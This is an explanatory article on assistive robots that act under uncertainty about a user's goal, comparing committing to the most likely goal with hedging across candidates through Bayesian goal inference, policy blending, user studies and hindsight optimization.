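# Committing to One Predicted Goal or Hedging Across Several: How Assistants Act When Unsure What the User Wants

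## Helping someone whose goal is not yet known

In robotics and artificial intelligence, a machine that assists under goal uncertainty has to help a person toward a goal the person has not stated, or has stated only in part. The machine infers the goal from what the person does, and it usually has to begin helping before the evidence is conclusive. Its designer must therefore decide whether it should act for the most likely goal or take actions that would be useful under several possible goals. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, trace assisted control of remote machinery back to 1963, when Goertz proposed manipulators for radioactive material that could turn a crank from an operator's imprecise movements.

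A person who cannot lift a fork might use a joystick to steer a robotic feeding arm toward one of three bites of food on a plate. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) point out in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* that such input devices are often noisy and have fewer degrees of freedom (independent directions of movement) than the arms they control. Direct teleoperation, in which the arm only follows the joystick, is therefore tedious and makes many goals impossible to reach. An automatic controller could do much of the work, but only the person knows which bite they want, and the first forward push of the joystick is consistent with all three.

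Roboticists call it *shared autonomy* when a person and an automatic system both act toward the person's goal. Each bite on the plate is a *goal hypothesis*, or candidate goal, meaning a goal the user may be pursuing. The assistant's *belief* is the set of probabilities it currently assigns to the candidates, for instance 50% for the carrot, 30% for the potato and 20% for the bread. The *cost-to-go* is the time or effort still needed to reach a given goal. A good assistant has to consider both a goal's probability and its cost-to-go, because the most probable bite may not be the closest to the fork.

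*Commitment* means acting as if one candidate were known to be the user's goal. For example, the arm moves toward the carrot. *Hedging* means choosing actions by their value under all the candidates, weighted by the assistant's belief in each. If the carrot and the potato are both on the left of the plate, moving left brings the arm closer to both.

### How inputs turn into a belief

Inferring a goal from joystick movements requires an assumption about how people move when they have that goal. The usual assumption is that users mostly move toward their goal efficiently, with some error. Dragan and Srinivasa write that the user "noisily optimizes" a cost function that depends on the goal. Someone who wants the carrot on the left may wobble but will seldom push right for long.

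The most common mathematical form of this assumption is maximum entropy inverse optimal control, also called maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. "Inverse" refers to the direction of the reasoning, from observed behavior back to the costs that the behavior keeps low. Many probability models can match the same behavior, and the maximum entropy principle selects the one that adds no preference beyond what the data require. The result is a short formula for the probability of a path ξ, given a goal g:

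p(ξ | g) ∝ exp(−C_g(ξ))

Here C_g(ξ) is the cost of path ξ for someone who wants g. The probability of a path falls exponentially as its cost grows, so paths of equal cost are equally likely, and a path that costs one unit more is about 2.7 times less likely.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) developed the model in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They first learned how drivers trade off road types, speeds and turns. They could then use those preferences to estimate where a driver was going from the first part of a trip. In one example, a car with five possible destinations heads west. Three of the destinations lie to the east, and driving west is such an inefficient way to reach them that their probability falls almost to zero. The route so far hardly distinguishes the other two, so their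 relative probabilities depend mainly on the prior, the probabilities assigned before the trip began. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents the same exponential model.

Dragan and Srinivasa applied the idea to robot arms. For each goal, their method adds the cost of the path so far to the cost of the best way to finish it, then subtracts the cost of the best path from the starting point. A large result means the user would be taking a long detour to that goal, so it is probably not the one they want. This works better than picking the object nearest the hand, because a hand moving straight toward a bottle can pass close to a cup and be nearest to the cup for part of the way.

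The belief itself comes from Bayes' rule. After each input the assistant multiplies its old probability for every goal by the likelihood of that input under that goal, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

new belief in g ∝ p(input | present position, g) × old belief in g

Suppose that only two bites are left, A and B, and that the assistant starts at 50% for each. The user then makes three inputs, each twice as likely from someone who wants A as from someone who wants B. In the exponential model, this happens when the input's cost is about 0.69 units lower for someone who wants A. The odds in favor of A are 2 to 1 after the first input, 4 to 1 after the second, and 8 to 1 after the third.

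| Inputs so far | Weight of A to B | Belief in A | Belief in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 89% | 11% |

One input that is twice as likely under B would take the belief in A from 89% back to 80%, so the estimate can recover from a slip of the hand. But more inputs do not always identify the goal. With the third bite back, A and B are close together on the left and C is on the right. If each push to the left is twice as likely under A or B as under C, the beliefs in A, B and C go from a third each to 40%, 40% and 20% after one push, then to 44%, 44% and 11% after two. Further pushes to the left keep lowering the belief in C, but the beliefs in A and B stay equal.

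Recent systems keep this update but use the resulting belief differently. The system in *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) helps toward the most likely goal. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) describes a controller that averages the movements for all the goals, weighted by the belief. In *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026), a neural network learns how much help to give based on the belief.

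The update can go wrong in several ways. If the assistant leans toward A, moves the arm that way, and then counts the arm's new position as a sign of what the user wants, it raises its own belief in A without having learned anything. Javdani and colleagues avoid this feedback by scoring only the user's inputs, not the robot's movements. The multiplication also treats every reading as new evidence. A joystick held to the left for half a second and read twenty times a second yields ten readings. If each favors A by two to one, together they raise the belief in A from 50% to 99.9%, although the user made only one decision.

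The assumption of efficiency is also questionable, since people plan badly, change course and fail. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model the person as a planner who thinks only a few steps ahead and replans along the way, so their system can infer a goal even from actions that do not achieve it. Gaurav and Ziebart, of the University of Illinois at Chicago, found that engineers usually train these models to predict paths, and that a model that does this well may still be poor at telling goals apart. They instead train the model to predict the goal directly. A belief of 89% is therefore reliable only if the user model behind it is accurate.

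### The goal as the hidden part of the problem

The standard mathematical model for choosing actions based on a belief is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It extends the Markov decision process, in which a decision-maker sees the state of the world at every step, picks an action and receives a reward or penalty. What happens next depends only on the present state and the action. In a POMDP, the decision-maker does not see the whole state and has to act on observations that are more likely in some states than in others.

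Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, explain the model using the example of a robot lost in an office building. The robot may be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. They write that acting on the most probable location is sometimes good enough, but not in general, because a lost robot may do better to read a sign first. They therefore have the robot choose its actions using the probability of every possible location. If the robot computes these probabilities correctly, they contain all the information from its past observations that is relevant to its current location, so it doesn't need to store the history.

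In the feeding case, the controller can measure the arm's position with sensors in every joint, but it can't measure the user's goal. Javdani and colleagues therefore define the state as the robot's position together with the goal, and treat only the goal as uncertain. The actions are the arm's movements and the observations are the user's joystick inputs. The cost covers the time and effort of reaching the bite. It can also include a penalty for departing from the user's command, because earlier work suggested that people like to stay in control. The model assumes the goal stays fixed while the arm moves, so the belief about the goal changes only when the user gives an input.

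An exact solution to a POMDP would weigh how much each action advances the task and how much it reveals about the user's goal. Computing one is generally intractable, so practical systems approximate it. Javdani and colleagues use hindsight optimization, which scores each action by its belief-weighted cost-to-go as if the goal were about to become known. Much older and simpler designs keep only the most likely goal and a confidence score for it, and help with that goal alone.

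### Acting too soon and helping too late

An assistant that works from a single predicted goal may act on a wrong prediction. For example, a robot arm may move its fork toward the potato when the user wants the carrot, and the user has to notice, push against the arm and bring it back. Liu and colleagues explain that people notice late because they cannot see the robot's prediction, and when two objects lie in roughly the same direction, an efficient movement toward one looks just like an efficient movement toward the other. The user can see the mistake only once the arm has clearly diverged, and by then it needs a large correction.

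Whether a commitment comes too early depends on the stakes as well as on the belief. *Premature commitment* happens when the expected loss from being wrong still exceeds the expected gain from being right. For example, if help toward the right bite saves the user 4 seconds and help toward the wrong one takes 10 seconds to undo, then at a belief of 67% the expected gain is 2.7 seconds and the expected loss is 3.3, so committing after one input is premature. At 80%, the gain is 3.2 seconds and the loss is 2, so commitment is no longer premature. But if a wrong movement knocks food off the plate and loses the user 40 seconds, even 89% is too low, because the expected gain is 3.6 seconds and the expected loss is 4.4. No fixed threshold therefore suits both situations. Passing the break-even point makes commitment better than giving no help, but not necessarily the best choice.

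An assistant that waits until it is nearly certain may also leave the user to do the hard part alone. In the worked example, an assistant that requires 99% confidence has to wait for seven inputs. If the bites are closer together, so that each input is only 1.2 times as likely under A as under B, reaching 99% takes 26 inputs, and the fork may get to the plate before then. In the three-bite example, where A and B are each at 44%, the assistant never reaches 99% as long as the user keeps pushing left. Javdani and colleagues note that predicting a single goal in cluttered scenes is difficult and sometimes impossible.

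Liu and colleagues' robot arm shows how a threshold produces this failure. While the user holds the joystick, the robot's share of control stays at its baseline until its belief in the leading goal exceeds a set value, 60% in the settings they plot. If two bites sat side by side on the left of the plate, its belief in each would stay under 50%, and the arm would give no extra help reaching that side, although the user clearly wants to go there.

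Dragan and Srinivasa describe a trade-off between over-assisting and under-assisting, and they place designs on a scale from timid (little help even when confidence in the prediction is high) to aggressive (much help even when it is low). *Learning Arbitration for Shared Autonomy* (2019) argues that hand-writing a rule that is neither too timid nor too aggressive is difficult, and that the confidence estimate the rule relies on is noisy. It proposes learning the rule from interaction with users.

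### Commit, hedge, wait, probe or ask

At any moment, the assistant on the feeding arm can commit to the most likely bite and drive the fork there, which saves the most time if the prediction is right. It can hedge by moving the fork to a point close to several bites, which is slower than heading straight for the right one. It can also wait for more input, which avoids sending the fork to the wrong bite but leaves the user to do all the work in the meantime.

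The remaining options gather information. A *probe* is an action or proposal made mainly to learn which goal the user has. For example, the arm might drift a little toward the carrot, and the controller would then watch whether the user goes along or pushes back. Liu and colleagues use a similar approach they call legible motion, in which the arm moves toward the leading goal along a path that no other goal would explain well, so that the user can spot a wrong guess early and correct it. Unlike a probe, this movement shows a goal the arm has already chosen. The assistant can also ask the user directly, by voice or on a screen. Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledge that a user could name the object through a graphical interface, but they consider prediction from movement often faster and more natural, and it lets people change their minds halfway.

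Kaelbling and colleagues warn against separating helping from learning too sharply. In a POMDP every action affects both, since stopping to ask delays arrival and moving forward may reveal something. Javdani and colleagues chose a method that never acts just to gather information. They expected the user to keep supplying inputs anyway, and they thought a system that treats the user as an oracle to be questioned would be frustrating. That reasoning is sound for a joystick that delivers a stream of inputs, but weaker when the person gives one instruction and then looks away, because waiting then brings no new evidence.

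The best option can also change within a single reach. While the fork is far from the plate, moving forward brings it closer to all three bites, so the assistant doesn't need to predict which one the user wants. Nearer the plate, moving left brings the fork closer to the carrot and the potato but farther from the bread. Once the fork is midway between the carrot and the potato, moving sideways toward one takes it farther from the other. If the assistant still considers both equally likely at that point, it can only guess, wait, or find out which one the user wants.

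## Committing to the most likely goal, and what a wrong guess costs

A *predict-then-act* design picks the candidate goal with the highest probability and helps with that goal only, even when another goal is almost as likely. In 2012 Dragan and Srinivasa gave the approach a general form, which they called *policy blending*, and robots from 2025 and 2026 still use their formula.

### From a predicted goal to a movement

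A blending robot goes through the same four steps at every moment of control:

1. It computes a belief over the candidate goals and keeps only the leading one.
2. It plans a path from the arm's present position to that goal.
3. It computes a *confidence*, a number between 0 and 1 that should track how likely the prediction is to be right.
4. It moves the arm to a weighted average of the user's command and its own plan.

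The weighted average is

next position = (1 − α)U + αP

U is the next position that the user's command alone would produce, and P is the next position on the robot's planned path. The weight α, called the *arbitration*, rises with confidence. When α is 0, the user teleoperates the arm directly, and when α is 1, the arm follows only the planned path.

Suppose the user pushes the joystick to the right at 2 cm per second, toward the bread, while the robot predicts that the user wants the carrot and plans to move left at the same speed. The fork moves right at 1 cm per second if α is 0.25, stands still if α is 0.5, and moves left at 1.2 cm per second if α is 0.8.

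When the prediction P is exactly on target, blending passes only a fraction (1 − α) of the user's error to the arm, so the user can be twice as far off and still succeed at α = 0.5, and five times as far off at α = 0.8. When P is wrong, the user has to aim past the true target, on the side away from P, by α/(1 − α) times P's error to keep the arm on target. That distance equals P's error at α = 0.5 and is four times as large at α = 0.8. At α = 1 the user can't correct the error.

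Dragan and Srinivasa prove that when an arm stands still between two opposing commands, the user can always find a command that moves it, except in contrived cases where the robot's plan exactly cancels every possible command, or where the robot has full control and plans to stay where it is. The proof does not show that the arm will then move toward the goal the user wants.

Dragan and Srinivasa also use the formula to compare older kinds of assistance, which differ largely in how they set α. A force field that pushes an arm away from obstacles amounts to a constant α. A robot that finishes a grasp by itself once the hand is close enough has an α that jumps from 0 to 1.

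### Confidence and the robot's share of control

The confidence measure in the 2012 experiments depends only on distance:

c = max(0, 1 − d/D)

Here d is the distance to the predicted goal, and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. If D is 30 cm, confidence is 0.5 at 15 cm and 0.9 at 3 cm. Dragan and Srinivasa then compared two ways of setting α from this confidence. Their *timid* mode raises α with confidence up to a ceiling, so the user always keeps some control. Their *aggressive* mode takes over completely once confidence passes a threshold. The table shows both modes with invented settings of 30 cm for D, a ceiling of 0.6 for the timid mode, and a threshold of 0.3 for the aggressive mode.

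| Distance to predicted goal | Confidence | Timid α | Aggressive α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 24 cm | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 18 cm | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 9 cm | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 3 cm | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 |

With these settings, an aggressive robot takes full control of the arm while the fork is still about 20 cm from the food. The user's commands then have no effect, even if the robot has picked the wrong bite, and the robot gives control back only if its confidence drops.

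Distance is easy to compute, but it measures how near a goal is, not whether it is the right one. If a fork is 3 cm from both the carrot and the potato, the robot's confidence is 0.9 in whichever one it picked. Dragan and Srinivasa mention the probability of the predicted goal as an alternative. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* uses the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely goals. That gap is 0.78 when the beliefs are 89% and 11%, and zero in the three-bite example, where A and B are tied at 44%. α therefore stays low when the top two goals are tied, which is when picking one is least justified. Like a fixed threshold, though, the gap also keeps the robot from helping the user move toward the side that A and B share.

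### When the robot's own motion counts as evidence

A common shortcut in goal prediction can let a robot's own movement raise its confidence in its guess. Javdani and colleagues point out that many predictors use only the arm's starting and current positions and ignore the user's inputs in between. This works if the user alone moved the arm, but once the robot helps, some of the movement is the robot's own.

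Suppose the fork is 10 cm from each of two bites, A and B, which lie 12 cm apart, and that the exponential model makes a path less likely by a factor of e for every extra 2 cm of travel. A stray touch on the joystick has put the belief in A at 55%. The robot moves the fork 2 cm toward A while the user does nothing. The fork is now on the shortest path to A, but reaching B through this point takes about 1.6 cm more than going there directly. The shortcut counts that detour as evidence for A, and the belief in A rises to 73%. After another 2 cm, still with no input from the user, it is 88%.

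Javdani and colleagues' fix scores only the user's inputs, each at the position where the user gave it. The belief in the example therefore stays at 55% while the joystick is idle, and a push toward B lowers it wherever the fork is by then.

That repair fixes the belief, but the robot's own motion can still raise its confidence. If confidence depends on the distance from the robot's hand to the predicted goal, each step toward that goal raises the confidence and gives the robot more control over the next step. This could not happen directly in the 2012 experiment, which measured distance from the user's own arm pose, tracked by a camera. Joystick users have no such pose, and in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025) measure from the gripper. Their confidence in an object is 0.3 times the agreement between the user's command and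 the direction to the object, plus 0.7 times a term that approaches 1 as the gripper reaches the object. At contact, a user who pushes straight away from the object with a command of length one subtracts 0.3 from 0.7, so the confidence is still 0.4. The researchers tuned the two weights in a small pilot study so that users could still correct the robot.

Aggressive help can also cause wrong guesses by changing how people steer. Dragan and Srinivasa found that their predictor picked the right goal less often under aggressive help than under timid help, because people steer less precisely when the robot is doing most of the work. In their 2012 extended abstract, *Assistive Teleoperation*, they add that aggressive help spoils the data for a predictor that learns from its user. After a wrong guess, the recorded path shows the user's reaction to the robot rather than how the user would normally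 reach. Counting only user inputs doesn't remove this effect, because the inputs have changed too. Javdani and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people give commands without taking the assistance into account.

### The 2012 study

Dragan and Srinivasa asked eight students, four men and four women, to steer a robot called HERB to grasp an object from a table. A camera tracked each participant's body, and the pose of their arm served as the command U. The table always held two objects, and the participant always had to fetch the farther one.

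The experimenters varied whether the prediction was correct, how difficult the task was, and the mode of assistance. For correct predictions, they told the robot which object the participant was after. For wrong ones, they had it predict whichever object was nearest, so that it headed for the wrong object until the participant's arm came closer to the right one. The target was within comfortable reach in easy tasks and at the limit of the tracking interface's reach in hard ones. Each participant did all four combinations of correctness and difficulty in both the timid and the aggressive mode, for 64 trials across all participants. Participants first practised without assistance so that the analysis could allow for differences in skill.

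Trials took about 28 seconds on average. They took 22.9 seconds longer for hard tasks than for easy ones, 30.1 seconds longer when the robot's prediction was wrong than when it was right, and 19.4 seconds longer in the aggressive mode than in the timid one. All three differences were statistically significant. The interaction between mode and correctness was also significant, meaning that aggressive help was worse than timid help specifically when the robot was wrong.

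| Task | Faster mode | Mode that participants preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, robot right | About the same | Split |
| Hard, robot right | Aggressive, for every participant | Aggressive |
| Easy, robot wrong | Timid | Timid |
| Hard, robot wrong | Timid | Timid |

Dragan and Srinivasa also expected aggressive help to work better on hard tasks when the prediction of the user's goal was right, and timid help to work better on easy tasks when it was wrong. Their test for this three-way interaction gave p = 0.11, which they call marginally significant, though it misses their own threshold of 0.05. The study had eight participants, which leaves the question open, and they expected a larger group to strengthen the effect.

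Participants mostly preferred the mode that saved them time, with a correlation of 0.66 between the time difference and the stated preference. There were exceptions. On hard tasks with a wrong prediction, some participants strongly preferred the timid mode even though it saved them less time than it saved others. On easy tasks with a right prediction, some chose the timid mode although it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. A few people in the aggressive mode followed the robot's motion without noticing that they were no longer steering. In *Assitive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, a short report of the same experiment, Dragan and Srinivasa add that participants who had seen the robot err stopped trusting the aggressive mode and could not tell from its motion whether it was right this time. A wrong commitment can therefore make later, correct ones less useful.

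These results helped Dragan and Srinivasa reconcile two earlier studies that seemed to conflict. You and Hauser found that users preferred a fully autonomous mode in a complex motion-planning problem, while Kim and colleagues found that users preferred manual control for grasping objects. Dragan and Srinivasa attribute the difference to difficulty, since autonomy saved a lot of time in the first setting and little in the second. In their 2013 journal article, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, they conclude that arbitration should depend on the robot's confidence in itself, its confidence in the user and even the particular user.

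The way the experimenters staged the errors limits how far the results generalize. They made the prediction wrong in half the trials by design, so that rate doesn't indicate how often a working robot would be wrong. With only two objects, a participant who rejected one had in effect identified the other. Participants could also always undo the errors by moving closer to the right object, so the results don't cover errors that do more than waste time, such as knocking over a glass on the way to the wrong object.

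The error rate also depends heavily on the predictor. After the experiment, Dragan and Srinivasa used the recorded movements to test the nearest-object rule against their path-based method, which compares the route so far with the best route to each goal. The path-based method identified the right object for much more of each movement. The target was always the farther object, which put the nearest-object rule at an unfair disadvantage, but they estimate that the path-based method would still do better after correcting for this.

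They then moved the other object around on the computer to find where the path-based method failed. When one object stands directly behind another, the two look equally likely until the hand passes the nearer one, and a small wobble shifts the prediction toward the farther one. In other layouts, the method wrongly favored the rightmost object. Some participants moved one joint at a time, which no model of efficient reaching predicts.

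### The break-even point

A designer can use results of this kind to decide when to commit. Let p be the chance that the prediction is wrong, G the gain from committing to a right prediction, and L the loss from committing to a wrong one. Committing pays on average when

(1 − p) × G > p × L

or, rearranged, when p is less than G/(G + L). In the earlier examples, with a gain of 4 seconds and a loss of 10, the limit on p is 4/14, or about 29%, so the assistant needs a belief above 71%. With a loss of 40 seconds the limit falls to about 9%, and the assistant needs a belief above 91%.

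Dragan and Srinivasa report that in their data the aggressive mode was more efficient overall only if the robot was wrong in less than 16% of cases. Under the rule, L/G at this break-even point is (1 − p)/p = 0.84/0.16 = 5.25. This implies that, compared with timid help, a wrong aggressive commitment lost about 5.25 times as much time as a right one saved.

The study's other figures allow a rough estimate in seconds. Half the trials had wrong predictions, and the aggressive mode was 19.4 seconds slower on average. The time it lost when the prediction was wrong therefore exceeded the time it saved when the prediction was right by twice that, 38.8 seconds. Together with the ratio of 5.25, this puts the gain at about 9 seconds and the loss at about 48. Wrong predictions added 30.1 seconds on average across the two modes, which works out to less than 2 seconds in the timid mode and nearly a minute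 in the aggressive mode. So almost all of the delay came from acting aggressively on the wrong guess, and very little from the guess itself. These estimates are reconstructed from published averages that combine easy and hard tasks, and they are noisy because there were only eight participants.

By the same rule, any threshold implies a ratio of L to G, even if the designer has measured neither. An assistant that takes over at a belief of 60% acts as if a wrong commitment loses 1.5 times as much as a right one saves. A threshold of 80% implies a ratio of 4, and one of 90% a ratio of 9.

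The p in the rule is the actual chance of error. The robot's estimate of it may be far off, for instance if the robot counts repeated readings of one held joystick as separate evidence. The measure c is a distance, not a probability, so a threshold on c can't represent a break-even point unless someone first records how often predictions at each distance are right.

L also varies, depending on how far the robot carries the arm before the user notices and how fast the robot gives way afterwards. Halving the loss from 48 seconds to 24, with the gain still at 9, would raise the tolerable error rate from 16% to about 27%. Making recovery easier can therefore help a designer as much as improving the predictor.

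### Getting out of a wrong commitment

When HERB moved aggressively toward the wrong object, Dragan and Srinivasa saw participants quickly move against the robot to regain control. This lowered the robot's confidence, which reduced α, and the arm followed the participant again. Dragan and Srinivasa consider this situation easy to identify and remedy, but the trials that combined a wrong prediction with aggressive help still had the worst results.

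The robot can also check for the conflict directly. Dragan and Srinivasa compare the direction of the robot's plan with the direction the arm actually moves, using the dot product, which is positive when the directions agree and negative when they are opposed. They also compare the user's path with the paths typical of right and wrong predictions. In their plots, right and wrong predictions separate early in the movement. A controller that checked for this conflict could release the arm before its goal estimate was corrected.

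In *BlenDAgger* (2026), a person teaches a robot by correcting its learned behavior. The person gets more control when their command differs from what the robot would do, when the robot's uncertainty is high, or when the person pushes hard. The controller computes α separately for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation, so someone who disagrees only about the gripper's height takes back control of the height and leaves the rest to the robot. It also smooths α over time so that the person can adjust to the changing amount of control. With this kind of rule, a push against the robot lowers its share of control at once, whereas a rule that depends only on confidence in a goal doesn't respond until the push has changed that confidence.

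People can only correct an assistant's wrong guess if they notice it. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, tested whether it helps to tell users the robot's predicted goal. Twenty-five participants steered a robot arm to put groceries on a shelf and to sort recycling, with the joystick alone in one condition and with help from the same blending controller in the others. Some trials gave no information about the prediction. In others, a screen or a synthetic voice presented either the predicted object or every candidate with its confidence.

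All four kinds of feedback increased the share of time in which the robot's predicted goal matched the participant's real goal, and reduced how often the prediction switched during a trial. They did not differ significantly, so showing the robot's whole belief did not measurably improve coordination over naming only the leading goal. The effect on trust was weaker. When the screen marked only the predicted object, trust rose from 4.56 to 5.52 on a seven-point scale in the sorting task. No other kind of feedback raised trust significantly in either task after correction for multiple tests.

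Belsare and colleagues count each switch in the predicted goal as a user correction. Fewer switches suggest that person and robot agreed sooner, but the count doesn't measure how long or how hard a participant had to push. Participants also knew which condition they were in. Still, the finding is relevant to the 2012 complaint that users could not tell whether the robot was right, and it suggests an easy way to reduce L without changing the controller.

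### Predict-then-act in 2025 and 2026

Most early systems needed a list of the objects on the table before they could predict anything. VOSA (vision-only shared autonomy), a 2025 system by Belsare and colleagues, builds the list itself. A depth camera on the arm's wrist records the scene, software removes the table and background, and an object detector counts the objects. A clustering algorithm then groups the remaining points into that many clusters, and the center of each becomes a candidate goal. The robot still needs to know in advance where it may place objects after grasping them.

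The rest of VOSA is close to the 2012 design. It picks the object with the highest confidence and blends, with α capped at 0.8. It calculates confidence from only the current command and position, without using the earlier path. This keeps the system simple but discards the evidence that made the 2012 path-based predictor better than the nearest-object rule.

Eighteen participants used VOSA, plain joystick control, and a version of shared autonomy whose designers had given it a list of objects. When that list was complete, in a task of moving two objects onto pedestals, VOSA was significantly faster than the joystick alone, and its time was within about 10% of the version with the list. It needed somewhat more joystick input than that version, which Belsare and colleagues attribute to small corrections of noisy predictions. When the list omitted the target, the version with the list kept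 steering toward the wrong objects and took far longer than VOSA. Belsare and colleagues say participants could override this steering only because α was capped.

Three of the eighteen participants preferred the plain joystick in every task, including the one where assistance worked nearly perfectly. On average, these three rated their trust in the joystick at 6.0 out of 7, and in either kind of assistance at about 4. Some participants in the 2012 study likewise accepted a slower mode to keep control.

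*SAPS* (2026) applies the idea to learned robot policies. It combines a person's commands with a pretrained *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its experiments compare three arbitration rules with joystick control and with the model acting alone. One rule uses the similarity between the person's command and the model's, one blends the two commands, and one relies on takeover. Fourteen people took part in the simulated experiments and thirteen in those on a real robot.

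| Success rate | Model alone | Joystick alone | Similarity | Blending | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 8.3% | 44.0% | 75.0% | 44.0% | 65.5% |
| Real robot | 8.3% | 34.5% | 67.2% | 64.3% | 77.4% |

The model almost always failed on its own, but in nearly every case people did better steering it than working without it. The rules ranked differently in simulation and on the real robot. In simulation, blending did no better than the joystick, though its successful trials were faster (17.8 seconds against 23.2). On the real robot, it nearly doubled the success rate. Such evidence supports sharing control in general more strongly than it supports any one formula for α.

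*Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) raises a sharper objection, based on household robots that help without being asked. Systems that infer the user's current goal and then plan toward it help only once one goal seems much more likely than the others. When there are many possible goals, this can take so long that no time is left to act.

The objection matters more when a task takes few actions. Suppose every action by the user is twice as likely under the true goal as under any other, and all goals start out equally likely. To reach a belief of 80%, the assistant needs 2 actions if there are 2 candidate goals, 6 if there are 10, and 9 if there are 100. Nine informative inputs may not matter on a joystick, which delivers many inputs a second, but they do in a kitchen, where making a cup of coffee may take only six or seven actions. The assumption is also optimistic, because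 early actions often fit several goals equally well, as when the user takes a mug from the cupboard to make coffee, tea or cocoa.

An assistant can avoid the delay by predicting the user's next action from their habits, without inferring a goal. Patel and Chernova tested two such methods, SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, which earlier studies had scored against fixed recordings of people's routines. In their simulation, a language model played the user and could accept what the robot did, undo it or move the object elsewhere. On the recordings, the two methods scored 0.63 and 0.68 on the F1 measure, which combines the share of the robot's actions that were right with the share of the user's actions it anticipated. With the simulated user, the scores fell to 0.22 and 0.002. On balance, STREAK added work equal to about 160% of the actions the user would have taken without a robot.

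Much of the damage came from compounding errors. A misplaced object put the home in a state that was missing from the method's training data, which led to more errors, and the method then retrained on data that included its own mistakes. Patel and Chernova tried leaving out the robot actions that the user had rejected, but this made the results worse, and they suggest that the cleaned data resembled the real situation even less. A joystick predictor can remove the robot's motion from its evidence by counting only the user's inputs. In a household, the robot's actions have changed the objects themselves, and selecting different data cannot undo those changes.

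The size of the collapse depends on the simulated user. With a scripted user who doesn't react to the robot, STREAK saved about 20% of actions but disturbed 48% of them. Both users are simulated, and Patel and Chernova say the result should be checked in studies with real users.

Patel and Chernova's own method, GAP, infers the user's goals and predicts which goals are coming next. It acts when its confidence in an action passes a threshold and the timing fits, and it does not soon repeat an action that the user has just rejected. It saved a net 17.7% of the user's actions, against 44.4% for an ideal helper that knew the future. Its actions were right 62% of the time for the goal in progress and 53% of the time for goals the user had not yet started. With the loss ratio of 5.25 from the 2012 arm study, an assistant would have to be right 84% of the time to break even, and neither kind of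 help would reach that. Patel and Chernova instead count one action lost for undoing a wrong move and one action saved for a right move, so in their simulation a guess can be worth making if it is right just over half the time.

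## Choosing actions that are useful under several goals

A hedging assistant weights an action's value under each candidate goal by the probability it assigns to that goal, so it needs no confidence threshold and can help while several goals are still plausible.

### Scoring an action under every goal

Suppose a fork is 10 cm from each of three bites, and the assistant thinks there is a 50% chance the user wants the carrot, 30% the potato and 20% the bread. With the fork at (0, 0) and distances in centimeters, the carrot is on the far left at (−8, 6), the potato is slightly left of center at (−2.8, 9.6), and the bread is on the right at (6, 8). The assistant has to choose the next 5 cm of movement. The table shows the total distance the fork travels for each move if it then goes straight to the bite the user wants.

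| Next 5 cm | Carrot (50%) | Potato (30%) | Bread (20%) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward the carrot | 10.00 | 11.71 | 16.18 | 11.75 |
| Toward the potato | 11.71 | 10.00 | 13.06 | 11.47 |
| Toward the bread | 16.18 | 13.06 | 10.00 | 14.01 |
| Straight ahead | 13.06 | 10.39 | 11.71 | 11.99 |

The best move is toward the potato, although the user is more likely to want the carrot. The potato lies between the other two bites, so moving toward it adds less than 2 cm of travel if the user wants the carrot and about 3 cm if the user wants the bread. Moving toward the carrot adds more than 6 cm if the user wants the bread. A predict-then-act robot would head for the carrot, or give little help because it assigns the carrot a probability of only 50%.

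In symbols, the weighted total is

Q(b, a) = Σ b(g) Q_g(a)

The sum runs over all candidate goals g. Q_g(a) is the cost of taking action a and then acting optimally for goal g, and b(g) is the probability the assistant assigns to that goal. The assistant takes the action with the lowest sum. In Javdani and colleagues' version for robot arms, Q also depends on the arm's position and the user's current input.

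### What hindsight optimization assumes

Each number in the table is calculated as if the fork will go straight to the right bite after its next move. This assumes that the assistant will learn the user's goal immediately after acting, which is usually false. Planning with this assumption is called *hindsight optimization*, or QMDP. The name QMDP comes from the method's use of the action costs (Q-values) of an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), in which nothing is hidden. Javdani and colleagues credit the method to *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995).

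The assumption makes the problem much smaller. Solving a POMDP exactly requires working out how every possible series of future inputs would change the belief, and what the assistant should do in each case. Even with only two possible inputs at each moment, there are more than a million possible series over 20 moments. Under hindsight optimization, the assistant solves a separate planning problem for each goal, with no uncertainty, and then adds up the weighted results. The table needed only 12 entries, one for each combination of four moves and three goals.

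Javdani and colleagues also cite Fern and Tadepalli, who studied an even simpler assistant that only suggests actions for the user to accept or reject. Choosing its suggestions optimally is PSPACE-complete, so computer scientists do not expect any fast method to solve every case. Fern and Tadepalli also showed that a simple greedy rule has bounded regret, meaning there is a limit to how much worse it can do than the best possible assistant.

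The assistant still needs a cost-to-go for each goal, which depends on what the user will do. Javdani and colleagues describe two ways to estimate it. The assistant can predict the user's future inputs and plan around them, or assume that the user will stop giving inputs and the robot will finish alone. They chose the second for their experiments because the cost of moving straight to a goal at a fixed speed has a simple formula, and because errors in the user model then can't distort the costs.

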